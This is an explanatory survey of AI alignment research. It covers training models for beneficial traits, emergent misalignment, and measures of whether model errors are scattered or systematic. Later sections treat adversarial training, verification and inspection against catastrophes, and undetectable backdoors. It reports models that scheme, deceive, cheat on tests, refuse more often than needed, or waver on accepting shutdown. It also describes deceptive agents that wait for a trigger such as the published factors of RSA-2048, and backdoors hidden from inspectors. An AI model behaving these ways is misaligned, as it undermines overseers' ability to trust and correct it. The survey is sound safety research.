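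A language model wrote conversations that test each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law, education and engineering. The conversations were designed so that neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be a good response. In one kind of engineering scenario, for instance, the model being tested has to plan a risky firmware update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and the training reward depended on meeting them.

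Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline received only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning. For the trait-trained model, they replaced 5% of the standard data with the new conversations. On unseen conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. Its score for corrigibility rose from 0.264 to 0.468, which still leaves much room for improvement.

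The more important tests were 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes. They covered deception, exploiting loopholes in rewards, safety, health advice and more. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model also did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, although by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

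In a stricter test, the special 5% of the data came only from health conversations. The resulting model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on special data that contained no health or science conversations, and it improved on health evaluations.

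The improvement came from the reward, not from the conversations alone. Rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, none of the ten improved significantly. The trait-trained model also did at least as well as the baseline on their science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following tests.

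The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline, 23.9% of the time compared with 13.2% on the alignment evaluations, and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday conversations. Refusing can be a mild form of safe incompetence, since the user gets no help but the model does no harm. Refusals don't explain the overall result, because the trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations even where neither model refused. But they may explain some of the gains that matter most for safety, because on prompts that neither model refused, its score for not scheming rose by only 0.002 and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning fell by 0.003.

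Failure rates also remained high in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Deceptive tool use fell from 91.3% to 67.8%, and scheming from 68.0% to 39.4%. Average behaviour improved substantially, but these results are far from the worst-case guarantee that Christiano wanted.

### Contrary prompts and later training

To test whether a user could switch off the trained trait, Jagadeesh and colleagues began the test conversations with instructions to act as a careless source of medical advice. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, less than half as far. Instructions to give careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the training had not made the model less responsive to instructions in general.

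They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, much as Wang and colleagues had done. This time the comparison was with a model from before the reinforcement learning. The scores fell by these amounts:

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
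| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but in the trait-trained model the harm spread much less to other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the beneficial traits may not be the cause. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might entrench a model's behaviour just as well. Fine-tuning the original baseline as well would have separated the two explanations.

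*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on benign data could erase a behaviour that researchers had installed while preserving the model's abilities. Developers who instil good traits therefore need to test for them again after each round of training, even if the new data seem harmless and the model performs as well as before.

### General character or resemblance to the training data

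Traits may spread this way because training changes a model's general character. A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of people from text. Later training on harmful examples may make it act more like a bad person in general, while beneficial examples may make it act more like a good one. If so, good traits should spread to new domains as readily as bad ones.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside GPT-4o. They split the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that grew stronger after harmful fine-tuning. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. The health-only experiment also fits this explanation, because conversations about health have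 little to do with cheating on programming tasks.

The other explanation is that a trait spreads only as far as new inputs resemble the training data. Li and colleagues argue for this using their distance measure. They compared four models trained on insecure code with the original models instructed to be evil. Harm fell with distance from the training data in the trained models, with an average correlation of −0.75, compared with −0.08 in the instructed models. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil character. However, the average for the instructed models conceals wide variation, from −0.66 to +0.69.

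Li and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning does not always change a model in the same direction, as it would if good and bad character lay along a single internal dimension. They identified the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, then removed it from a copy of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction instead reduced them to 1.3%.

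The clearest evidence that resemblance to the training data matters comes from attempts to repair misaligned models. Wang and colleagues reported that training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that misalignment could remain hidden even after training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Their models answered the usual test questions well but became misaligned again when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks.

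Mixing harmful and harmless examples from the start had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. They also trained GPT-4.1 on the educational examples that had seemed harmless in Betley's experiment. The model became misaligned, but only when the test prompts contained cues from that training.

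There is less evidence about how much the spread of good traits depends on similarity to the training data. In OpenAI's early experiments, documents meant to encourage good behaviour had a weaker effect on less similar tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues saw a much wider spread, but they suggest that many of their evaluations, though different on the surface, depend on a common tendency toward honesty. If so, the training and test prompts may be similar in the way that matters. They compared subjects and task formats, not distances inside the model, so their results don't settle the question.

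Their survey of existing models also offers only limited support for a single good character. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment evaluations, the average correlation between two evaluations was about 0.11, which is higher than chance would produce but low enough that a model's honesty on one test predicts little about its behaviour on most others. The link that Hunter and colleagues found between cooperation and compliance with harmful requests also suggests that desirable traits do not always occur together.

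Resemblance seems to explain more of the evidence, if it means similarity as the model represents it. Such similarity can connect subjects that people consider far apart, and it probably reflects associations in the text the model first learned from. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to change these associations with invented documents. The attempt failed to stop misalignment from spreading when a model learned to exploit loopholes in its reward. About 19,000 documents did create a new association, which made models that exploited loopholes judge ethical questions more by consequences. The existing association between cheating and other bad behaviour may have been harder to remove.

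The evidence also does not establish that good traits spread as readily as bad ones. The experiments on harmful traits mostly used short fine-tuning on models that already behaved well, so their behavior had much more room to get worse than to improve. The OpenAI experiment instead used reinforcement learning within a much larger training run. A fair comparison would need the same method and amount of training for both kinds of trait, and models with as much room to improve as to get worse.

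An agent's good behaviour may depend more than its skill does on inputs resembling its training data, so in unfamiliar situations it could become less safe while remaining capable. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found that putting inputs into an unfamiliar form with the same meaning could leave a model's usefulness nearly unchanged but greatly increase its safety failures, in one model from 2.3% to 43.0%.

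## Reasoning models whose errors are scattered or systematic

The insecure-code models sometimes gave a decent answer and sometimes a malicious one to the same question, whereas the CoinRun agent ran to the right in level after level. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which pattern is more common when language models fail, and how this changes with task length and model size.

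They were testing co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 proposal that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. If this holds for AI, the failures of very capable systems may resemble industrial accidents caused by distracted operators more than deliberate scheming.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model that answers it twice says 11 and 13. Its average answer is 12, which is off by 2, so its squared bias is 4. Each answer is 1 away from that average, so the variance is 1. The average squared error is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, which is the sum of the two parts:

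error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". Here it is 1/5, or 0.2, so the error is mostly systematic. If the model's answers had been 9 and 13, their average would be 11, the squared bias 1 and the variance 4. The total error would still be 5, but error-incoherence would be 4/5, or 0.8, so the error would be mostly scattered.

Hägele and colleagues applied this to tasks that each model did at least 30 times. For coding tasks, they recorded which tests the model's program passed in each run and split the squared error as above. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced squared error with KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They found similar trends with other formulas.

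The name "incoherence" caused much of the dispute that followed. In the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the technical term has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 rarely errs, yet its error-incoherence is almost 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything also counts as highly coherent.

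One of the study's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, and Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post.

### Longer reasoning goes with more scatter

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The models answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired real software, and answered safety questions on subjects such as being disconnected. In all these settings, the share of error that was scattered rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The increases differed in size. On the software tasks, o3-mini's share started lowest but rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose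 less.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To reduce the effect of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors in the longer half were substantially more scattered.

That comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes scatter. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a later forum post, suggests that a long argument can make more answer choices look plausible than a short one can. This would be a property of the questions, so the result might reveal little about the models.

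The study's own results also suggest that length is not the cause. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the scattered share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model that reasons unusually long without being given a larger budget may be doing so because it is unsure, whereas a larger budget gives it more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

Results for other kinds of consistency also differ. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that long reasoning made Qwen3 models' answers more consistent when researchers reworded a question. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether each of seven models gives probability estimates that agree with one another, and finds that the two most coherent models reasoned the least. Within individual models, the correlation between reasoning length and incoherence ranged from −0.22 to +0.25.

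Averaging several attempts reliably reduces scatter. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. In the example with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, averaging 16 answers would cut the variance to 0.25 and its share of the error from 0.8 to 0.2. Like the majority vote in Christiano's plan, averaging helps only with errors that the copies don't share. It is also often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent can't undo its first attempt before making a second.

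### Whether larger models are more erratic

The relationship with model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then tested models of different sizes on each group. Larger models performed better on every group. The scattered share of their errors fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend there was noisy. Gemma 3 models also showed a rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

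RobertM argued that the study's abstract emphasized the increases, although the share fell or stayed level in most comparisons. A co-author replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, because a survey and an experiment with small networks both linked greater ability with more scatter. In the survey, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the survey measured people's impressions and deserves little weight.

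A more serious problem lies in the formula. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, showed that when every answer is a single letter, the measure is approximately

error-incoherence ≈ (answers that differ from the model's most common answer) / (wrong answers)

They scored some invented sets of nine answers with the original study's code:

| Nine answers, where A is right | Error-incoherence |
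|---|---|
| A eight times, B once | 1.000 |
| A four times, B three times, C twice | 0.997 |
| A, B and C three times each | 0.940 |
| A once, B eight times | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score, slightly higher than one that answers at random, so a model can look more erratic as it improves. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gets five questions right in eight attempts out of ten, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other five. Ten of its answers differ from its usual answer to the same question and 60 are wrong, so it scores 10/60, or about 0.17. A larger model gets five questions right every time and the other five right nine times out of ten. Five of its answers are unusual, and those are its only wrong answers, so it scores 5/5, or 1.

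The same is true of the coding measure. If a model's program passes a certain test with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the scattered share of the error is p.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families.

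The original measure is still useful for the narrower question of whether a model's errors are slips or settled mistakes. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores high because its one error is a slip. But the score doesn't show that larger models behave more erratically, and in these data they behave less so.

A similar effect may explain part of a finding about agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that average success across ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. Variance between runs grew by a factor of at least 2.37 in the four models that did best on long tasks, and by a factor of less than 1.3 in the other six. A pass-or-fail outcome with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%, so a model's variance rises by a factor of about 3.4 when its success rate falls from 95% to 80%. The success rate of Mistral Nemo,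 one of the weaker models, fell from 53.5% to 8.1%, so its variance by this formula fell too, because it nearly always fails.

On short factual questions, systematic errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, errors that varied between attempts were much rarer, while errors that a model repeated every time were about as common or slightly more so. This fits what Hägele and colleagues found for easy questions. Comparing a model's answers with each other can't catch the repeated errors, but comparing them with a different model's answers might. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters consistently gave a wrong answer, a Llama model with 70 billion consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

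### Bias without a bad aim

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time through lack of skill also has high bias, even though its failure is benign. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam, with a red herring added to some versions of the questions. The red herring lowered the share of written reasoning that matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the answers remained coherent and consistent.

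This problem also affects the experiment with small networks. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and recorded 20,000 of its paths. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step, then let them take 2,048 steps on their own. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster as size increased. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

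RobertM objected that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, so the result is almost no evidence about systems with wrong aims. That seems right. Like the cloned driver, the networks had to continue from wherever their own mistakes took them. Their training data, unlike the levels in CoinRun, was also consistent with only one goal, so the experiment could not show whether a network would learn the wrong goal.

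A commenter on RobertM's post offered a better argument for the study's relevance. An agent that keeps its skill but has the wrong goal should usually fail the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did, because it can still pursue that goal competently. If capable models' failures are mostly scattered, that is some evidence against Soares's prediction that skill will generalize further than good aims. The commenter called this evidence extremely weak, and RobertM replied that a deceptive model could appear friendly but erratic for as long as anyone was measuring it.

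Hägele and colleagues also distinguish two sources of bias. A model may depart from its training objective, or the objective itself may be wrong. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind. Making models more capable would not remove this kind, so they recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

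The measure used by Hägele and colleagues works only where somebody knows the right answer. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) argues that it therefore misses models whose answers stay consistent while gradually diverging from reality. Kinne has a commercial interest in this argument as the founder of a method for detecting such drift, but Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the same limit on what they can measure.

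Variance has several possible causes too. Another forum critic distinguishes an agent that loses track of an early instruction, one that never looks up a fact it needs, and one whose principles conflict. All three might produce scattered errors, but they need different remedies. Graham and colleagues add that a coherent model may vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. Varied behaviour can also be skilful, since the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random.

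### Newer models and self-contradiction

To exclude ambiguity and indifference, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another language model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a fraction p of the answers falls into each position, then

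H = −(sum over all positions of p · log p)

and e to the power H is the effective number of positions. It is 1 if the model never contradicts itself and 2 if it is evenly split between two positions.

The 16 models without special fine-tuning, which included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code had about 2.4 positions (an H of about 0.89). When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

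These contradictions complicate the evidence that emergent misalignment leaves skill intact. Costa and Vicente found no detectable loss of knowledge after training on insecure code, but Graham and colleagues found that accuracy on school math problems fell from 94% to 78%. Loss of skill can't fully explain the contradictions, because the Hitler model contradicted itself often and still scored 95%. Mixing in an equal amount of harmless data restored consistency in models that Graham and colleagues had trained to give politically slanted economics answers.

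The low rate of contradiction in ordinary models is also less reassuring than it seems. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the questions they count as clear-cut are largely the kind developers already train models to answer. The test therefore shows that current models are consistent mainly on the kinds of questions they were trained to handle.

### Hard tasks and unfamiliar ones

The main experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* have a similar limitation, because they compare tasks by length and difficulty rather than by how much they differ from the training data. For the table-clearing robot, clearing up after a dinner for twelve in its first home is long and hard but entirely familiar, while clearing a table with one plate and a box of pills in the second home is short but involves something new. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) accordingly treats consistency under identical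 conditions and robustness to changed conditions as separate properties.

A direct test would run the same agent many times in both homes and compare its bias and variance. Rewording a question is a limited version of this test. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Qwen3 models became more consistent across rewordings as they grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but even models that reasoned at length often changed their answers. Rewording leaves the task unchanged, so these results provide little evidence about situations where the right action is different.

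Scattered failures can be safer than systematic ones, as they were in the game with the coloured spheres, but random actions carried little penalty there. Hägele and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time they repeated one question about being disconnected. If an agent accepted being switched off in only half its runs, its operators could not rely on the off switch.

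The harm can be large even when the scattered share is high. Suppose the table-clearing robot throws out the pills at one dinner in 100 and leaves them alone at the rest. By the formula for a single test, its error-incoherence is 0.99, close to the maximum, but the family still loses its medicine three or four times a year.

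## Learning to avoid catastrophes with adversaries, proofs and inspection

A robot that throws out the family's pills at one dinner in 100 can still have a good average score if it does well at the other 99. But some events are so bad that good performance the rest of the time can't make up for even one. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes*, first published in May 2016, calls these events catastrophes and describes a model of learning in which an agent could avoid them completely while still making ordinary mistakes. The model defines what robust training would have to achieve, and researchers have since looked for practical methods to achieve it.

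### The model

In Christiano's model, an agent does its task over a series of episodes. For the table-clearing robot, each dinner is an episode. Every episode produces a transcript (the full record of what the agent observed and did) and a reward between 0 and 1.

During training, the developers can also consult an oracle, such as a quality inspector at the robot company, who judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so the robot can learn what counts as a catastrophe before it enters anyone's kitchen. During a real episode the robot can't consult the oracle, because no inspector has time to approve each movement.

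The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
2. The agent's observations were plausible, so people have a right to expect the agent to handle them.

Christiano measures performance by two numbers: the probability that the agent ever causes a catastrophe, and the total reward it earns if it doesn't. A robot that leaves half the plates on the table earns little reward but may have no chance of causing a catastrophe. Measuring the two separately prevents high reward from hiding a catastrophe, as it can in a single average. *Trial without Error* (2017) makes the same distinction for a car learning to drive. The car may drive slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian, even at the start of training.

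The oracle's job gets harder as agents become more capable, because a person may not recognize a harmful action. Christiano therefore wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. Daniel Ziegler worked on an experiment in training a story filter against attackers. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), he described the difficulty of overseeing more capable agents as one of two main parts of the alignment problem.

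### Shah's objection

The model assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah pointed out that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the oracle looks only at outcomes, no policy is safe, because in some environments the gas main explodes no matter how the robot clears the table. The oracle must therefore also judge whether the agent's decisions were knowably going to cause something bad.

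Another commenter replied that Christiano's first condition already requires this. Shah's point was that the requirement changes the goal of training to preventing only the catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen. Shah thought this was closer to making the agent robustly corrigible than to preventing every catastrophe. The narrower goal seems better for a useful robot, because a robot that had to prevent every possible disaster might spend its time checking for hazards such as gas leaks instead of doing its work.

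Shah also doubted that developers need to train against catastrophes separately, since even a corrigible agent of modest ability would know enough to avoid them. Wei Dai answered that without such training, developers might get an agent that only looks corrigible on the training distribution, and Shah agreed.

### Searching every possible situation

With unlimited access to the oracle, developers could make an agent safe by "hardening" it before each episode:

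1. Run the agent in every possible environment and record the transcripts.
2. If the oracle calls a transcript catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If no transcript is catastrophic, begin the real episode.

This process ends if the agent is good enough at learning. Christiano showed that the agent has to repeat step 2 at most as many times as it would need to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus once per episode.

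The trouble is that there can be too many sequences to check. If the robot makes 10 yes-or-no observations during dinner, it can encounter 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences. With 50 observations, there are about 10¹⁵, and a computer checking a million per second would need about 36 years to check them all. A single image from ALVINN's camera had 960 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²⁸⁹ possible images.

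### An adversary instead of a full search

Christiano proposed replacing the full search with a game between the agent, A, and an adversary, B. B is a second learned program that acts as the environment. It might set the table, put a pill box under a napkin and send in a toddler. B wins if the oracle classifies the resulting transcript as catastrophic.

In this form of adversarial training, A and B play games before each real episode until B has lost N in a row. If B wins a game, it receives a reward of +1 and A trains on the transcript with a reward of −1. If B loses, it receives −1.

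The number N limits how often B can still expect to win. If B had a 1% chance of winning each game, A would survive 300 games in a row only about 5% of the time. But this limit gives little information about situations that B never tries.

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversaries at DeepMind found failures in minutes that random tests would have taken days to find or missed entirely. Some agents navigated 3D mazes as well as people on average but failed completely in certain very simple mazes. Kohli and colleagues also warn that a weak adversary gives false confidence, because many image classifiers that withstood weak attacks got essentially nothing right under stronger ones.

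Christiano did not think adversarial training could work alone. In 2018 he gave an example in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A day of searching would then reveal 16 failures, and a year only 24. The world is much larger and more complicated than any training process, so it will keep producing failures that the adversary had no time to find.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, adds two problems. People may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the developers had, and an intelligent agent may behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

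A good guess about which situations are dangerous can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find a catastrophic policy. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, considers a learner that must choose among several policies. Suppose one policy causes a catastrophe in one situation out of a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion tests to find that situation. If the developers instead draw test situations from their own guess about which ones are risky, and that guess gives each dangerous situation at least 1/1,000 of the probability an ideal guess would give it, each test has at least a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the policy.

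The post calls this requirement a "grain of truth" and says it may be very hard to meet, because the guess must be good enough for every policy. A developer who never imagined pills on a table would give that situation no weight. The method also needs at least one policy that never causes a catastrophe and a training environment that the agent can't escape.

### Proving that no catastrophe exists

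Verification means trying to prove that no input in a given set can lead to a forbidden output. One method, interval bound propagation, follows a range of inputs through the network instead of a single input. Suppose part of a network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for each layer gives limits on the final output. If the robot grips an object only when the final output exceeds 2, and the upper limit on that output is 1.1, the robot won't grip anything for any input in the range.

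These limits can be too wide. If a later layer subtracts the value a from itself, the true result is always 0, but a method that uses only the two ranges gives limits of −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, so the method may fail to prove that a safe network is safe. Any proof it does produce, however, holds for every input in the range.

Developers can also use certified training, which teaches a network to keep the limits on its outputs narrow. Kohli and colleagues reported in 2019 that this lowered the provable error rate for classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. The provable error rate is the highest error rate any adversary could cause by changing the images within set bounds. They also wrote that formal verification did not easily scale to the large networks of the time.

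A proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what the network must never do, and writing one may be a harder problem than the network's size. "A tiny change in brightness must not change the label" is easy to write as mathematics, but nobody knows how to write "do not use your skill against the family" that way.

Christiano suggested using a learned model of the overseer as the specification. This model could be slow, because developers would need it only in training, to help turn a slow, reliable judge into a fast, reliable agent. But the proof would then show only that the agent satisfies this model, which may contain mistakes.

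Shah thought that proving that an agent meets a specification would require consulting it many more times than ordinary training does, and that the gap would grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano replied that this might not be true if the required property is easy to satisfy and the agent's task takes up most of its capacity. This exception may apply to avoiding deliberate harm, but nobody has shown that it does for a capable agent.

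### Reading the network

Developers can also examine a network's internals to see when it would fail. If, as Christiano argued, the machinery behind a malign failure also runs during training, they may find it there. They can then create situations that would trigger the failure and train the agent on them.

This use of inspection can select for malign networks that inspectors fail to recognize. Suppose a training process tends to produce ten kinds of malign network, and inspectors can recognize eight of them. If the developers retrain whenever the inspectors object, they may eventually get a network that passes because it is one of the other two kinds. Christiano warned that many rounds of this would leave only the failures people don't understand. He advised developers who were at all unsure of their tools to treat one discovered catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

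Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, thought inspection could plausibly catch a model that had learned a simple substitute for the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did, but probably wouldn't catch one that was already trying to fool the inspectors. Hubinger therefore favoured inspecting throughout training, so that deception never starts. This conflicts with Christiano's warning, because frequent correction also gives training more chances to select faults that inspectors can't see.

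In 2026 Christiano returned to lead ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* he gave a bleak account of what inspection could do. Developers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem, but they can't predict the rate from how the model works. When a model fails, he wrote, they can't tell from its internal activity that something has gone wrong.

His second statement goes somewhat too far, since Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in misaligned models. But they found it by comparing models they already knew were misaligned, and a worst-case guarantee would require inspectors to recognize faults nobody has seen in action.

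### Inputs that nobody can construct

An adversary can't test an agent on inputs the adversary can't produce. Evan Hubinger explored Christiano's proposed remedy in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The adversary instead describes a class of inputs, called a pseudo-input, and the overseer judges whether the agent would behave unacceptably on an input of that kind. Honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting both count as acceptable, so an agent can be acceptable and incompetent.

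Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody had factored it when Hubinger wrote. Finding the two factors is much harder than checking a proposed answer, which only requires multiplying. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, and a computer can check a 617-digit product almost instantly.

A deceptive agent could therefore behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. The adversary can't produce that input without factoring the number. But someone may publish the factors one day, and the agent would then know that its training was over. The adversary can still describe the input as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer who understands the agent might work out from this description what the agent would do.

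Hubinger estimates the danger of such a class roughly as

P(unacceptable behaviour) ≈ P(α) · P(unacceptable behaviour | α)

where α is the description, the first factor is the chance of meeting such an input in use, and the second is the chance that the agent would misbehave if it did. If there is a 1% chance that the factors appear and a 90% chance that the agent then turns on its users, the danger is about 0.9%. Training would try to reduce the largest such product that the adversary can find.

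The descriptions must not be too broad. "A situation in which the agent wants to kill everyone" describes bad behaviour by definition, so no agent could pass. Christiano wanted descriptions that a good agent can easily handle but that still let the adversary find any real fault. Weighting each description by its probability helps, since the descriptions no agent could pass would be very unlikely to occur with a good agent.

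Estimating the second factor without running the agent on the input is harder. To do so, the overseer has to understand how the agent makes decisions, so relaxed adversarial training depends on the same inspection tools that Christiano found lacking in 2026.

Hubinger also calculated how much reassurance testing alone provides. The calculation assumes that an agent fails at random with a fixed but unknown probability, and that every value of that probability is equally likely beforehand. After n acceptable decisions in training, the chance of at least one failure in m decisions in use is m / (n + m + 1). After a billion acceptable decisions, the risk is about 0.1% over the next million and about 91% over the next ten billion. Even these estimates hold only if the agent can't detect any difference between training and use, and the date alone could reveal one.

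### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptography limits what testing and inspection can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a program for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the program, then secretly sells applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

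Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only somebody with a secret key can create. The company adds a component that checks whether a few minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount, form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the component changes the decision. The bank can test as many applications as it likes and will almost certainly never find one that triggers the change.

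Testing won't find this backdoor, but someone who reads the program may notice the component that checks signatures. They can then describe the dangerous class of inputs as "applications with a valid signature" without being able to create one. Relaxed adversarial training could therefore catch this kind of fault when ordinary adversarial training could not.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the complete network and its training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved for two simple kinds of network that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network. It is not yet known whether this also holds for the methods that produce large language models.

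The result also limits what can be certified by examining a finished classifier. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that can't be fooled by small changes to an input. If the method allows an undetectable backdoor, there is another classifier that looks the same to every efficient inspector but can be fooled on every input. To certify a classifier, the bank would then have to control how the company trains it, for example by supplying the random numbers itself.

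The theorems may matter even though an ordinary developer has no reason to plant a backdoor. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that a model that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later resembles a network with a backdoor, although no outside attacker chose the trigger. ARC acknowledges that its results apply only as far as this analogy holds. The analogy seems weakest for the second construction, because gradient descent has no secret key to hide.

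Other theorems are more encouraging. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function's behaviour on one randomly chosen trigger, and a defender has to recognize the trigger when it arrives. It proves that defence is feasible for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. Defence is not feasible in general for circuits of moderate size, a class broad enough to include cryptographic functions.

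In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data, so the network has to use those examples to learn the rule for recognizing triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

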